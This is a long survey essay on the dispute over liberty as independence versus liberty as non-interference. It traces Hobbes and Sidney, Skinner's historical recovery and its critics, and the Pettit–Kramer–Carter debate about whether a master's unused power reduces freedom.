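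Wren's claim that disagreement leads to war is too strong. When two bodies disagree about a new law, the old law usually stays in force. If the girls cannot agree who is to cut, the cake stays whole, and hunger may lead them to try again. His warning applies best to decisions that cannot wait, such as who should command the army against the Irish rebels in 1642. Hobbes was right to think such emergencies dangerous, and a divided government needs some way of settling them, but they are a small part of what governments disagree about.

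Part of the regress argument still holds. The senate and the people acting together have no superior, and they could pass a law banishing a single landholder by name. Dividing power between them means that more people must agree before it can be used, but does not abolish it. The pasha can be executed when one man changes his mind, while executing the landholder requires the senate to propose it, the people to vote for it and a magistrate to carry it out. The landholder is much safer than the pasha and does not have to keep any one person's favour. But he still lacks the complete independence from the will of others that Sidney said liberty requires.

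### Simpson's version of the regress

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, uses this remaining exposure to argue that nobody can be free in the neo-Roman sense. His target is Pettit's theory of non-domination, on which a person is free only if no one holds uncontrolled power over her choices. Pettit says that the control must come from outside the powerful person, because if kindness or conscience were enough, the slave of a kind master would be free. In Pettit's scheme the state protects people from one another, and the people protect themselves from the state by being ready to resist it through votes, protests and, in the last resort, revolution.

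Simpson asks what protects each person from the people as a whole. If the people are strong enough to control a state, they are strong enough to crush any individual, and only their own restraint stops them.

Simpson supports this with a story about a slave and three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could do it together. In one version, one master is ready to attack and the other two are kind and refuse to join in. The slave is plainly at the mercy of the two kind masters, since the attack could go ahead if either changed her mind. In another version, all three are kind. Simpson argues that the slave is still not free, because only one master's wishes have changed. The slave would still be wise to keep all three happy.

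His real-life example is a Dalit, a member of the group that the Indian caste system treats as untouchable, who takes water from a village well that higher castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker. But if an angry villager seeks help to attack him, the man depends on the other villagers to refuse. If everyone in the village came to reject the caste system, he could draw his water without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' moral beliefs would have changed, and on Pettit's theory that change cannot make him free.

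Pettit might answer that three masters who have no plan to act together have no collective will that the slave could be under. But then, Simpson says, the people have no power over the state either, since most of the time they have no plan to resist it. He compares them to holidaymakers on a beach who could save a drowning man by forming a human chain, and who have that power before anyone has taken anyone's hand. If unorganised groups have such powers, the people dominate every individual. Otherwise the state dominates everyone, so in either case a person could escape domination only by living alone.

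Carter and Shnayderman (2019), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, reach a similar conclusion about a related theory. They argue that if the possibility of a constraint, however improbable, makes people unfree, then unfreedom is everywhere.

Like Hobbes, Simpson follows the chain of protectors to its end and finds one whom nobody controls. He also quotes Hobbes's remark that the weakest man can kill the strongest by joining with others. But Hobbes concluded that people need an absolute sovereign, while Simpson concludes that they have to rely on one another's civic virtue. He says a theory of freedom must allow for this. He thinks social norms cannot replace virtue, because people have to enforce them. He adds in passing that machines might one day provide protection that depends on nobody's intentions.

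### The republican answer

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) accept much of Simpson's argument. They agree that self-restraint does not remove domination, and that nobody could escape domination if every group of people who might act together already had the power to do so. But they deny that every such group has this power.

Their example is a woman who runs through a park each evening. Any two people living nearby could successfully attack her if they worked together. But even two who wanted to could not do it unless each knew that the other wanted to and they shared a plan for when and where to meet. In a healthy society it is risky to ask a neighbour whether he would like to help attack someone, so they will probably never find out. They might *acquire* the power to attack her, but they do not have it now, and she has no reason to fear every pair of neighbours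 she passes.

Some groups have power over a person before their members have agreed to anything. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black man or woman entering a café full of white customers in the American South in the early twentieth century. Each customer knows that if one of them orders the newcomer out, the others will back him up. They dominate the newcomer even if none of them gives the order. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a *capable* team, rather than a merely potential one.

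Lovett and Pettit think that the people of a good democracy can resist their government but cannot turn on a random individual. Citizens who protest against an abuse of power can expect support, because others share the same norms and civic groups are ready to organise, whereas someone who tried to raise a crowd against a harmless neighbour could expect condemnation, often from the same people. Lovett and Pettit admit that this will not hold where the government frightens its citizens or where citizens have stopped caring about politics.

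This is a good answer for the runner, and for most people most of the time, but it is weaker for members of a group that the majority dislikes. The customers in the southern café had power over the newcomer because of their shared attitudes, and in a better society different attitudes take that power away. Everyone else's decency is an outside obstacle to a single troublemaker, but for the people as a whole it is their own self-restraint, which Lovett and Pettit agree is not enough. A hostile majority can also act without forming a mob, by electing a government and using the police, who are already organised and have a plan. Courts and constitutions can slow it down, but they need officials who will obey them and citizens who will object if those officials do not. Simpson is right that an individual's last protection is what most other people are willing to do.

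However, this does not support Hobbes's claim about Lucca and Constantinople. As Simpson says, kings and generals are as exposed as everyone else to other people joining together against them, and the janissaries did so against two sultans. So the pasha faces the same danger from his neighbours as the landholder in Lucca does, and he also depends on the sultan. Simpson denies that good institutions can make the danger from groups less severe, but he calls it "a triumph of governance" when such attacks are unlikely. Harrington's reply to Hobbes requires only that the landholder have more immunity by the laws than the pasha. He does, because many people would have to combine to ruin him, while one man can execute the pasha, even though neither is entirely safe from the will of others.

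## How historians recovered the dispute and where they disagree

By the middle of the nineteenth century, most English writers on liberty assumed, much as Hobbes had, that people are free when nobody restrains them. They no longer asked whether the subject of an unlimited ruler could be free, and few mentioned that anyone had thought otherwise. Historians and philosophers recovered the neo-Roman view in the late twentieth century. They still disagree about how many people held it, and about whether Harrington's quarrel with Hobbes over Lucca was part of a larger debate.

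### How liberty as independence dropped out of view

After James II lost his throne in 1688, the neo-Roman side seemed for a time to have won. The Whigs, the party most opposed to absolute monarchy, claimed that England was now a free state. Skinner's *Liberty as Independence* (2025) follows this claim through the next hundred years. According to James Alexander's *Skinner and Liberty* (2026), the Whigs' argument came to embarrass them. If liberty meant not living at another's will, critics could ask why wives and slaves lived that way, and why a free people needed a standing army and a huge public debt.

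The American colonists turned the argument against Britain. In 1764 the British government, deep in debt after the Seven Years' War, decided to tax them directly, although they elected nobody to Parliament. In *Quentin Skinner on Liberty*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, Skinner describes how John Dickinson responded in his *Letters from a Farmer*, telling the colonists that a parliament able to take their property without their consent had made them slaves. As with ship money, the colonists objected less to the size of the tax than to who could impose it.

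Richard Price defended the colonists in similar terms in his *Observations on the Nature of Civil Liberty* (1776). Alexander lists nine writers who argued against Price, among them the lawyer John Lind, the Methodist preacher John Wesley and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Some said comparing taxpayers to slaves made light of real slavery. Josiah Tucker, whom Laborde quotes, added that the colonists did not object to slavery as long as they were free themselves and could enslave others. This was a fair charge against slave-owners such as George Washington, but it did not show that Parliament had a right to tax them.

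Other critics said that Price had misunderstood the word "liberty". Their own definition came from Hobbes, partly through the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf. Le Mauff explains in *Libres, au risque de l'arbitraire ?* (2026) that, on this definition, people give up their natural independence when they submit to a government, in return for certain guaranteed rights. The English jurist William Blackstone listed the rights to security, personal liberty and private property. Thomas Mortimer, a writer on economics, said that the law allows whatever it does not forbid and that everyone's rights rest on this permission, which is very close to Hobbes's view that subjects are free where the law is silent.

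The view that won modified Hobbes's. Skinner points out in the interview that most later writers thought threats, as well as physical obstacles, take away liberty. For them, a traveller who hands his purse to an armed robber does not act freely, which avoids one of the oddest results of Hobbes's definition. But on their view a power that nobody has used or threatened to use still takes away no liberty, so the woman whose ruler leaves her alone is as free as she was on Hobbes's.

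William Paley gave the most influential statement of the new view in his *Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785). He defined civil liberty as being restrained by no law except those that serve the public welfare. Laborde quotes his complaint that the rival idea of liberty was "unattainable in experience" and would only raise hopes that no government could satisfy. Paley also thought that defining liberty as security against future oppression confused liberty with what protects it. This second argument is better than the first, because an ideal may be worth having even if nobody fully reaches it.

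Skinner thinks liberty as independence lost because it was too radical. If dependence is slavery, then colonies, monarchies, marriages and many kinds of employment all need changing, and after the French Revolution this frightened people who might once have accepted the argument. Laborde notes that people often think the reverse, that the ideal was too conservative and elitist for a new commercial age. Alexander, drawing on Skinner's evidence, thinks it failed because nobody could live up to it and because the Whigs had discredited it by pretending that they had. Skinner's and Alexander's explanations are broadly compatible. People in power had found the argument useful in 1688 and dangerous by 1776, which gave them two reasons to prefer a less demanding definition.

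By 1832 the legal philosopher John Austin could write that liberty "can mean nothing else but exemption from restraint". The older idea still survived in places. Karl Marx called dependence on an employer wage slavery. John Stuart Mill treated liberty as absence of restraint in *On Liberty* (1859), but Skinner thinks he had changed his mind by *The Subjection of Women* (1869). When Mill married Harriet Taylor, he signed a statement renouncing his legal powers over her. The statement had no legal force, so he kept the powers and she had only his word that he would not use them.

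### Berlin's two concepts

Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) gave this debate the terms that philosophers still use. Berlin defined negative liberty as the absence of interference by other people, and positive liberty as being one's own master. Speaking during the Cold War with the Soviet Union in mind, he feared that positive liberty was easy to abuse, because a ruler who claims to know what people would want if they were wiser can force them to do it and say that he has set them free.

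The woman under the absolute ruler has a great deal of negative liberty, and Berlin accepted that a liberal-minded despot could allow his subjects this. She may have positive liberty too, if that means controlling her own desires and living by her own judgement. Sidney would still call her a slave because she has a master, and neither of Berlin's concepts accounts for this. The absence of a master is negative in form, but it differs from the absence of interference. Berlin discussed the wish to have a say in government, but he thought it different from the wish to be left alone, so he had no reason to ask whether being left alone by a master counts as freedom.

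### Pocock, Pettit and Skinner

The historians who began the recovery were more interested in citizenship than in the definition of liberty. In the 1960s Bernard Bailyn and Gordon Wood showed how often the American revolutionaries talked of virtue, corruption and slavery. J. G. A. Pocock traced this language back to Renaissance Florence in *The Machiavellian Moment* (1975). According to a 2005 review in the New York Review of Books, Pocock argued that Harrington took from Machiavelli the ideal of a balanced government whose citizens bear arms and put the public good first. Opposition politicians in eighteenth-century Britain then used this ideal to attack standing armies, government patronage and public debt, and the American colonists adopted it from them. Joyce Appleby and others have since shown that historians greatly exaggerated this tradition's role in creating the United States.

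A citizen in Pocock's sense takes part in politics. Sidney's definition of liberty does not require this, since a person could be independent of any master without taking part. Skinner was working on the connection between political participation and liberty in the 1980s. In 1994 he and Philip Pettit taught a seminar on republican freedom in Canberra, which Skinner later called a crucial moment for him.

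Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) turned the historical idea into a modern theory. It adds a third concept, freedom as non-domination, to Berlin's two and argues that governments should promote it. Pettit said that without Skinner's work he would never have looked for this idea in the republican tradition. But Pettit and Skinner disagreed about what makes power arbitrary. Pettit at first called power arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to follow the interests of the people subject to it. The historian David Wootton, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Conflicting ideas of liberty*, notes that Skinner rejected this definition as unhistorical. Skinner held that the word had kept its Latin meaning, so power is arbitrary if its holder can use it as he wills. Pettit later moved closer to Skinner's view by speaking of uncontrolled power.

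Skinner published three books on the subject. The first, *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998), expands a lecture he gave at Cambridge in November 1997. It claims that a group of English writers between 1649 and the 1680s shared the theory of liberty as independence and held that people can keep their liberty only under laws of their own making. Skinner compared the historian to an archaeologist who digs up buried treasure, dusts it off and lets people decide what they think of it.

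Skinner clearly accepted the neo-Roman theory himself. In 2002 he used it against Britain's new anti-terrorism powers, protesting that people were being told to hold their liberties "by grace of our rulers". As the reviewer in the New York Review of Books points out, he had made his name by insisting that old texts answered the questions of their own time, not ours. His political use of the theory is therefore a reason to check whether he sometimes found in the texts what he wanted for the present, though it does not make the theory wrong.

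Quentin Skinner's *Hobbes and Republican Liberty* (2008) presents Hobbes as the chief enemy of the neo-Roman theory and argues that he changed his definition of liberty to defeat it. That motive is hard to establish, but the book also explains how Hobbes could call the same person both free and unfree, which Lena Halldenius considers one of its main strengths. For Hobbes, people are both bodies that can move and subjects under obligations, and a law binds them only as subjects. Halldenius adds that Hobbes seems to need a second definition of liberty for subjects, and that Skinner does not explain how Hobbes can do without one.

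*Liberty as Independence* extends the history through the eighteenth century, which the first book had mostly skipped, and so explains how the neo-Roman idea of liberty lost support. John Locke, a minor figure in the first book, becomes central. Skinner now calls the idea "liberty as independence" instead of "neo-Roman". He also dates the victory of Hobbes's view to the end of the eighteenth century, so in this account Hobbes held a minority opinion that prevailed long after his death.

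Skinner (2025) recommends the older ideal to modern readers in his concluding chapter. He argues that it helps people see how subjection takes away liberty even without restraint. He also prefers to think of rights as created by particular independent communities rather than as universal moral claims. Wootton objects that this is fine for people who already live in an old parliamentary democracy but little help to anyone else. The objection seems right. The theory was meant to help the subjects of absolute rulers, but they belong to no independent community, so on this account they would have no rights to appeal to.

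### Whether the Romans held this view

Skinner says the theory came from Rome, but some of what Cicero and Livy wrote about liberty suggests a different theory. In it, a people is free when the same laws bind everyone, and it matters much less who makes them. Cicero said that the mark of a free city was the citizen's right to appeal against a magistrate, and that liberty "consists in the laws". He approved of letting citizens vote, but wanted the votes of the rich to count for much more.

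Livy tells a story that supports this reading. After the Romans drove out their last king, some young nobles plotted to bring him back. They complained that other people's liberty had become their own slavery, because they could get favours from a king, whereas the law treated everyone alike and could not be swayed. They had enjoyed depending on one man's will because he was their friend. Machiavelli, who drew on Livy's history, thought that most people want liberty in order to live securely, not to rule. He even cited France as a kingdom whose people were secure because the king had bound himself by countless laws.

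A defender of Skinner can answer by citing *On the Republic*, where Cicero says that a people under a king lacks, above all, liberty, which does not consist in having a just master "but in having none". Sidney made the same argument about the gentle master seventeen centuries later. The two theories also overlap, because nobody is anyone's master if the same laws bind everyone and nobody can set them aside.

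The evidence from Cicero and Livy is a problem for Skinner's claim that people are free only if they make their own laws, but it doesn't help Hobbes. Hobbes's sovereign is above the civil law and can repeal it at will, so its subjects would lack liberty on either reading.

The idea's Roman origins are also in doubt. The reviewer in the New York Review of Books finds something very close to it in Aeschylus's Greek play *The Persians* (472 BC). Aristotle reports that the democrats of his day defined freedom as living as one likes, since only a slave cannot do so, and he thought they were wrong. Hobbes himself blamed both Greek and Latin authors for the idea. Skinner no longer relies on the label "neo-Roman", so this evidence does little harm to his argument beyond complicating the idea's history.

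Another difficulty, which Laborde observes, is that the body of Roman law in which Skinner finds the theory was not mainly republican. An emperor's lawyers compiled the *Digest*, and it says that the Roman people had granted their power to the emperor. Medieval and later jurists relied on this same law but disagreed about whether the people could take their power back. Azo, an Italian jurist writing around 1200, held that they could, and later opponents of absolute kings adopted his reading. Others held that the grant was final, and Alexander notes that Hobbes put this argument with complete clarity in *De Cive*.

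Skinner can reply that a definition of slavery may be correct whoever wrote it. But the jurists lived under emperors, and they distinguished an owner's power over his slaves from an emperor's command over free people. Skinner's argument therefore depends less on the jurists than on moralists and historians such as Cicero and Tacitus, who extended the idea of slavery to political subjects.

Springborg suspects there is no theory here to recover. She thinks "freedom from domination" only loosely translates the Roman rule that a free man is one who is not a slave, which is close to a tautology in a slave society. She is right about the rule, but Milton and Sidney used it to argue that a king's subjects, whom the law called free, were in the same position as slaves. That claim is not a tautology, because it could be false, and Hobbes thought it was.

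Springborg makes a better point when she argues that Hobbes too worked within the Roman distinction between free people and slaves, and rejected only the conclusion his opponents drew from it. Her reading fits his account of conquest, in which the difference between a servant and a slave matters a great deal. It also suggests that the quarrel was less a clash between an ancient idea and a modern one than a disagreement about whom the word "slave" covers.

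### Whom Hobbes was attacking

Daniel Kapust and Brandon Turner argue in *Democratical Gentlemen and the Lust for Mastery* that for ordinary Romans *libertas* meant protection, especially from the powerful, while for the elite it meant political influence. They say Hobbes attacked ambitious men who used the language of liberty as protection to gain influence for themselves. Under his sovereign everyone would be equally subject, which would protect the weak from the great as well as from one another.

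This reading makes Hobbes more attractive than usual. A farmer with a violent lord for a neighbour may well prefer one distant king who keeps all the lords in order. The reading also fits Hobbes's dislike of people who set out to control their rulers, and then to control the controllers. But the argument concerns the motives of the people who talked about liberty, and an ambitious man can still be right that the king's power is arbitrary. Equal subjection protects the farmer from the lord, but it protects neither of them from the king. Kapust and Turner have probably explained part of what Hobbes was doing, and Skinner could accept most of their account.

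In the notes to *Quentin Skinner's Hobbes and the Neo-Republican Project*, Collins (2009) raises two further doubts. Hobbes said that his opponents thought everyone under a monarchy was a slave, but Collins objects that nobody, ancient or modern, had condemned monarchy so sweepingly. Collins also points out that in *Behemoth*, a history of the civil war, Hobbes blames readers of ancient books but mainly attacks the clergy.

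Collins is right about most of the English writers. Sidney and many of Parliament's supporters were willing to accept a king limited by law. Hobbes had a reason to ignore this position, because he thought a limited king was not a sovereign at all. If every real monarch is absolute, as he believed, then people who say that subjects of an absolute king are slaves are in effect saying it about all subjects of kings. But that conclusion depends on his own premise, which he was wrongly attributing to his opponents. The point about *Behemoth* is harder to answer, and it suggests that liberty was a smaller part of Hobbes's quarrel with his contemporaries than Skinner's book implies.

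### Whose independence counted

In the London Review of Books, Ellen Meiksins Wood mainly criticizes Skinner for studying words and leaving out the social conflicts in which people used them. She describes how, in December 1640, fifteen thousand people signed a petition to abolish bishops, and hundreds of them carried it to Parliament. A year later the Commons listed its grievances against the king in a Grand Remonstrance plainly meant for the public. Sir Edward Dering, who had opposed the king, was shocked to see members "remonstrate downward" and tell stories to the people. Fear of the crowd turned several of the king's critics into royalists.

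The same fear divided Parliament's own army. At Putney in 1647, officers and soldiers debated who should vote. Thomas Rainsborough said that the poorest man in England had the same rights as the greatest. Henry Ireton, Cromwell's son-in-law, wanted to keep power with men of property. The Levellers, the radicals whose ideas Rainsborough's side drew on, held that individuals must go on consenting to their government and cannot hand their power to a parliament permanently. Gerrard Winstanley went further and said that nobody could be independent while there was private property. Wood argues that Rainsborough would have called dependence what Ireton called freedom, and that we cannot tell from a theory of liberty as independence which of them was right.

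Skinner has since moved closer to Wood's position. In the interview with Mounk, he says a worker whose employer can dismiss her at will lacks liberty, even if the employer never does so. This extends the idea to economic life, as Wood wanted, but it does not answer her complaint about history, because it does not explain why most neo-Roman writers were content to leave out servants and labourers.

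The Levellers can also count as evidence for Skinner. They used the same argument as Parker, first against the king and then against Parliament, and claimed that a royal veto would make the people's safety depend on one man's will. People with very different interests could therefore share the argument. Wood shows that it leaves open who is to be independent, and of whom, but not that it is false or belonged to one class.

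### How much of the debate took place

The historian Blair Worden, reviewing Skinner's 1998 book in the London Review of Books, asked whether the battle between two ideas of liberty had ever happened. He said that Skinner's English writers used "liberty" and "slavery" in many senses, sometimes to mean oppression and sometimes the hold that landlords had over their tenants. Milton opens *The Tenure of Kings and Magistrates* with slavery to one's own vices. None of the writers acknowledged taking the idea from Roman law. Worden also thought that Skinner had the order of events backwards. In his view, the army and its allies got rid of the king first, and their writers then looked for ideas of liberty to justify it.

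The reviewer in the New York Review of Books adds evidence from 1642 that few of Parliament's defenders shared Parker's position. In a remonstrance that May, the two Houses denied wanting to take away the king's veto and asked only to act without him when the kingdom was in danger. They even said that the king's subjects had lived in freedom for many years before, which they could not have written if they thought that any dependence on a king's will was slavery.

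Worden complained that the eighteenth-century critics of liberty as independence seldom said whom they were criticising, and he guessed that they did not have Milton or Sidney in mind. Skinner's last book partly meets this objection, because Lind, Wesley and the others attacked Price openly, so there was a real dispute after 1776 about the meaning of liberty. But that dispute was with Price and the Americans, and Worden may still be right that nobody involved thought he was choosing between Hobbes and the writers of the 1650s.

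The more recent critics say many writers held both ideas at once. Wootton gives about a dozen examples. In 1734 John Hervey, a courtier whom Skinner counts as a plain defender of independence, placed liberty halfway between submission to another's will and the confusion that follows when people do whatever they like. Wootton also endorses Robin Douglass's objection to Skinner's use of Locke. Locke calls people independent in a state of nature, before there is a government, but does not describe their liberty under government as independence.

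Wootton's best example is Thomas Rutherforth, whose lectures on natural law appeared in 1754–56. Rutherforth defined liberty as the absence of restraint. He thought individuals could have it under an absolute monarch who ruled by law for the common good, but could be confident of keeping it only if the people had representatives in the government. He would have said that the woman whose ruler leaves her alone is free but can't be confident of staying free. Neither Hobbes nor Sidney says quite that, and many readers will find Rutherforth's view more sensible than either of theirs.

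Le Mauff likewise thinks that the two ideas existed side by side and that Skinner exaggerates the importance of a single turning point. He doubts Skinner's claim of an unbroken tradition from Rome, and he objects to using Montesquieu as a source for the new view, since Montesquieu also wanted protection from arbitrary rulers. Skinner could reply that two ideas may be incompatible even if most people mix them. Someone who says both that the woman is free and that she is a slave has contradicted himself. Rutherforth avoided the contradiction by giving up the word "slave".

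Reviewers have admired the scholarship of the last book more than its thesis. In *Finding Freedom* (2025), Richard Bourke calls its handling of the evidence meticulous and its thesis bold, and describes the thesis as both ethical and historical. Alexander accepts much of the history but rejects the ethics. He thinks Hobbes and his successors said what liberty is, while the Roman argument concerned only what it ought to be. This objection is too hasty, because "free" was the name of a legal status for as long as there were slaves, and a slave whose master was away for the day did not become free by doing as he liked. Samuel Moyn (2025) complains that Skinner has never shown much interest in what freedom is for. Martti Koskenniemi, a historian of international law, reviewed the book in July 2026.

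The sources contain two direct exchanges between the sides. In the first, Harrington answered Hobbes about Lucca in 1656, and he and Wren went on arguing until 1659. Harrington's answer is only a brief part of a long book, as Worden says, but it responds directly to the passage it attacks. The second exchange was between Price and his critics. Clarendon also attacked Hobbes, but as a royalist, and Sidney attacked him over coronation oaths.

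Most of the rest of the dispute is reconstruction. The idea of two schools that opposed each other for 150 years comes from Skinner, who combined arguments that were originally aimed at other people. But Hobbes did write that subjects are free where the law sets no rule, and Sidney did write that the slave of the gentlest master is still a slave. These claims conflict whether or not either man had the other in mind, so philosophers can ask which is true without waiting for the historians to agree.

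## Whether power that is never used reduces freedom

A person whose ruler has unlimited power but never uses it against him is free according to Hobbes and a slave according to Sidney. Philosophers have argued over the same case since the 1990s, and both sides now have better arguments than their predecessors did. Pettit, who first called his idea "anti-power" and later "non-domination", has worked out what having a master consists of. His main opponents, Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, define freedom much as Hobbes did, but they agree that a master's power usually makes people less free even when he doesn't use it. They disagree with Pettit only about power that makes no difference to what anyone can do.

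### Non-domination

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) starts from a single choice, meaning a set of options that a person can take or leave as she wishes. Someone interferes with the choice if he removes an option, penalizes it, deceives her about it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. Someone dominates her in that choice if he has the power to interfere more or less at will. Pettit's example is an employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks without interference, but only because her employer is willing to let her.

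Pettit thinks such a power makes someone an unfree person only if it affects her basic liberties. These are the choices that people need to live well in their society and that everyone can have at once, such as where to live and whom to associate with. Non-domination means having enough security against other people's power to interfere in these choices, and as much security as one's fellow citizens have. People have enough if they pass what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which means they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Law has to provide most of this security, but he allows that social norms or the prospect of ostracism can be enough to restrain some powers.

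By this definition a person can live under domination without knowing it. If she later discovers that someone had this power over her, she learns that she was less free than she thought. But Pettit thinks the holder must know about his power, because someone who is unaware of his means of interfering is not really able to interfere. Oddly, this implies that a man who inherits a plantation overseas does not dominate the slaves on it until he learns of the inheritance, although they have been his property since the previous owner died.

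### Counting what a person can do

Kramer and Carter hold that other people make someone unfree only by preventing her from doing something. Moen (2020) sets out their theory at length in *The Republican Dilemma*. Hobbes told Bramhall that a shut door is no impediment to a man who has not decided to go through it. Kramer and Carter's theory improves on Hobbes's in two ways. It counts obstacles whether or not the person wants to act, and it includes obstacles that would arise only if she tried. Moen imagines an open door that someone will lock if you walk towards it. You are unfree to leave the room even if you sit still all evening. In the same way, a master who would stop his slave from leaving makes her unfree to leave, even if he never has to stop her.

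Their theory also measures a person's overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to her. This gives a better account of the highway robber than Hobbes could. The traveller can keep his purse, and he can go home alive, but the robber has made it impossible for him to do both. The traveller has also lost every longer plan that includes both.

Because nobody knows exactly what other people will do, Carter and Ronen Shnayderman count a possible interference in proportion to how likely it would be if the person tried to do the action. They borrow the philosopher Joel Feinberg's comparison of a person's liberties to a railway network, in which each choice of track opens some routes and closes others.

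On this view, unused power can reduce freedom, either by making interference likely or by ruling out combinations of actions. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, suggests that the two sides may therefore reach the same judgements about how free people are. He thinks this might be because domination and the loss of options are the same thing under two descriptions, or because they are different things that usually occur together. If they are different, it should be possible to describe a case of one without the other.

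### Ann and Ben

An example with invented numbers shows where the theories agree and differ. Ann has 100 options and a master who would block each one with 1 percent probability. Ben has no master, and the law, which he helps make, fully secures 95 of the same options and forbids the other five, none of which is a basic liberty.

On average, 99 of Ann's options will be open (100 × 0.99), while Ben has 95, so Ann is freer if we count options. On the neo-Roman view only Ben is free, because Ann needs her master's permission for every option, whereas Ben lost his five under a rule that binds everyone and that he can help to change.

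Counting combinations of options makes Ann's lead bigger. Suppose that any ten of the 100 options can be combined in one plan, and that the master decides about each option separately. Ann has about a 90 percent chance of carrying out any given plan of ten (0.99 to the tenth power). Ben can carry out only the plans that avoid all five forbidden options, about 58 percent of the total. On the simple count, Ben would be ahead only if the master blocked each option with a probability of more than 5 percent.

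Ann might care about more than the average, though. If her master decides about each option separately, there is about a 63 percent chance that he closes at least one, but she is very unlikely to lose more than a few. If he instead makes a single decision, with a 1 percent chance of closing everything, she will probably lose nothing but may lose her whole way of life. Ann can expect 99 open options in both cases. Someone who is planning a career or a family could reasonably prefer Ben's 95 certain options to a small chance of ruin. Moen reports that some writers explain the preference for republican freedom as this kind of aversion to risk. It is a sensible reason to envy Ben, but only if the master is a real danger.

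Next, suppose that Ann's master will block anything she does unless she flatters him. Each of the 100 options can now be done with or without flattery, which makes 200 combinations. The master blocks all 100 combinations without flattery and still blocks 1 percent of the others, so Ann can expect to have 99 of the 200. Ben may flatter powerful people or not, as he pleases, so he has 190. Ann had more freedom than Ben before, but now she has about half as much. Anyone who counted only single actions would miss this, because she can still do nearly all of the 100 things.

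The complaint that dependence makes people servile therefore has a place in Carter and Kramer's theory, though Pettit had thought it would defeat them. If freedom is the absence of interference, he argued, a slave could win it by charming his master, which he called "liberation by ingratiation". Kramer answers with a story about Barry, a bully who won't let Ernest eat an apple until he has grovelled for a while. Kramer says that the grovelling gave Ernest no new freedom, because he was free from the start to grovel and then eat the apple, and was never free to eat it without grovelling. Moen draws a comparison with someone who has to work and save before he can buy a house. Saving is a step towards the purchase and does not create the freedom to make it. Pettit replies that this only softens the difficulty, but Kramer seems to be right. Ernest's flattery uses up an option he already had,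 and Barry's demand for it has made him less free whether he flatters or not.

Finally, suppose that the master wants nothing from Ann and will never act. She does not have to flatter him, and there is no chance that he will block anything. All 100 options and all 200 combinations are open to her, so she is freer than Ben by any count. She still lacks some liberty only if liberty means independence.

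Moen describes a similar example from Kramer. A giant strong enough to tyrannise a village prefers to live alone in a cave and loathes dealing with other people. The villagers know that he could do anything to them but almost certainly never will, so they live without fear. Kramer says that the giant fits Pettit's definition of a dominator but does not significantly reduce anyone's freedom. Skinner replies that if the giant could interfere at will and with impunity, "the community is wholly enslaved". The example shows that domination and the loss of options are different, even if they nearly always occur together.

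A master who will never act against Ann must be willing to let her end his power over her. The count of her options includes everything she might try, so if he would stop that attempt, an option is closed and Carter and Kramer can find a loss of freedom. But if she could succeed, his power would last only as long as she put up with it, and it is doubtful that she would have a master at all. That leaves power that its holder would not defend but that nobody else can take away, like the giant's strength, or power that only the holder can give up, like that of an owner who never interferes and never signs the papers.

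### Whether the harmless master takes anything away

Carter and Kramer can reply that Ann can do everything Ben can, and five things he cannot. It seems strange to call someone unfree when nobody will stop her, whatever she tries to do.

Carter and Shnayderman raise this objection against a related theory from List and Valentini's *Freedom as independence* (2016), which holds that freedom requires the robust absence of constraints, meaning that nobody constrains a person now or would do so if circumstances were somewhat different. List and Valentini give the slave of a non-interfering master as an example of someone who lacks this freedom. Carter and Shnayderman replace the slave in List and Valentini's description with an ordinary man called Mark, whose wife could stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. Mark's nap depends on his wife's goodwill, just as the slave's depends on his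 master's. If the mere possibility of interference makes the slave unfree, Mark is unfree too, and so is everyone who crosses a road in front of a driver. It would also follow that stabbing Mark does not reduce his freedom, since he had none.

Critics call this the problem of "cheap domination", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). If domination is everywhere, there is no point in complaining about it. Pettit can answer the example of Mark more easily than List and Valentini can, because he counts only power that someone can use at will, and Mark's wife would go to prison if she stabbed him. This answer works in ordinary cases, but Carter and Shnayderman object that a stabbing makes its victim unfree whether or not the courts punish it.

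List and Valentini support their theory with the example of the US Patriot Act, which gave the government new powers after the attacks of September 2001. Carter and Shnayderman use the same example to criticize the theory. They compare Joe, who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota, with Musa, a devout Muslim student from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. If only the possibility of interference matters, the Act takes the same freedom from both men, but if its likelihood matters, Musa loses far more. This shows that a good theory must take some account of likelihood, but not that likelihood is all that matters. Pettit says that domination gets worse as interference becomes more probable, so he can say that both men are under the government's power and that Musa is in the worse position.

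Pettit has more trouble with his own eyeball test. The villagers know that the giant will leave them alone, so they have no good reason to fear or defer to him. They seem to pass the test, and Moen concludes that Pettit will agree with Carter about who is free as long as Pettit relies on it. Pettit could answer that the test measures how much outside protection people have, and that the giant's mildness is not outside protection. But the test was meant to determine how much protection is enough, and it is hard to see why the villagers need protection from someone they know will never hurt them. Moen adds that guards and courts to restrain the giant would take up the villagers' time and restrict the giant without giving anyone a new option.

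The best argument that unused power reduces freedom concerns the freeing of a slave. Suppose Ann is the legal property of a harmless master, who one day signs a deed freeing her. He was never going to stop her from doing anything, so if we measure her freedom by what he would stop her from doing, the deed makes her no freer. Yet most people would say that it freed her. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer accept that, on this measure, whether a slave suffers interference is a matter of likelihood and does not follow simply from being a slave. Pettit considers this a serious fault because he thinks a slave is unfree by definition.

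The count does include part of what Ann gains from the deed. Moen points out that a slave cannot vote or make a binding contract, however kind his owner is, because officials will stop him. Other people may also buy or inherit him. Carter and Shnayderman say that a slave could be almost as free as anyone else only if his master were extremely unlikely ever to interfere, to sell him, or to die without arranging for his release. They call this "mind-bogglingly unrealistic" and add that we would have to wonder why such a master does not simply free him.

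Ann's neighbours and the courts treat her as someone who belongs to another person. The giant has no legal title to anyone, and nobody treats the villagers as his property, so his case lets us consider power without legal ownership. Suppose that he falls ill in his cave and loses his strength. Few people would say that the villagers became free that day, or that they had been slaves the day before. So our confidence that the slave of a harmless master is unfree seems to come largely from the slave's legal status.

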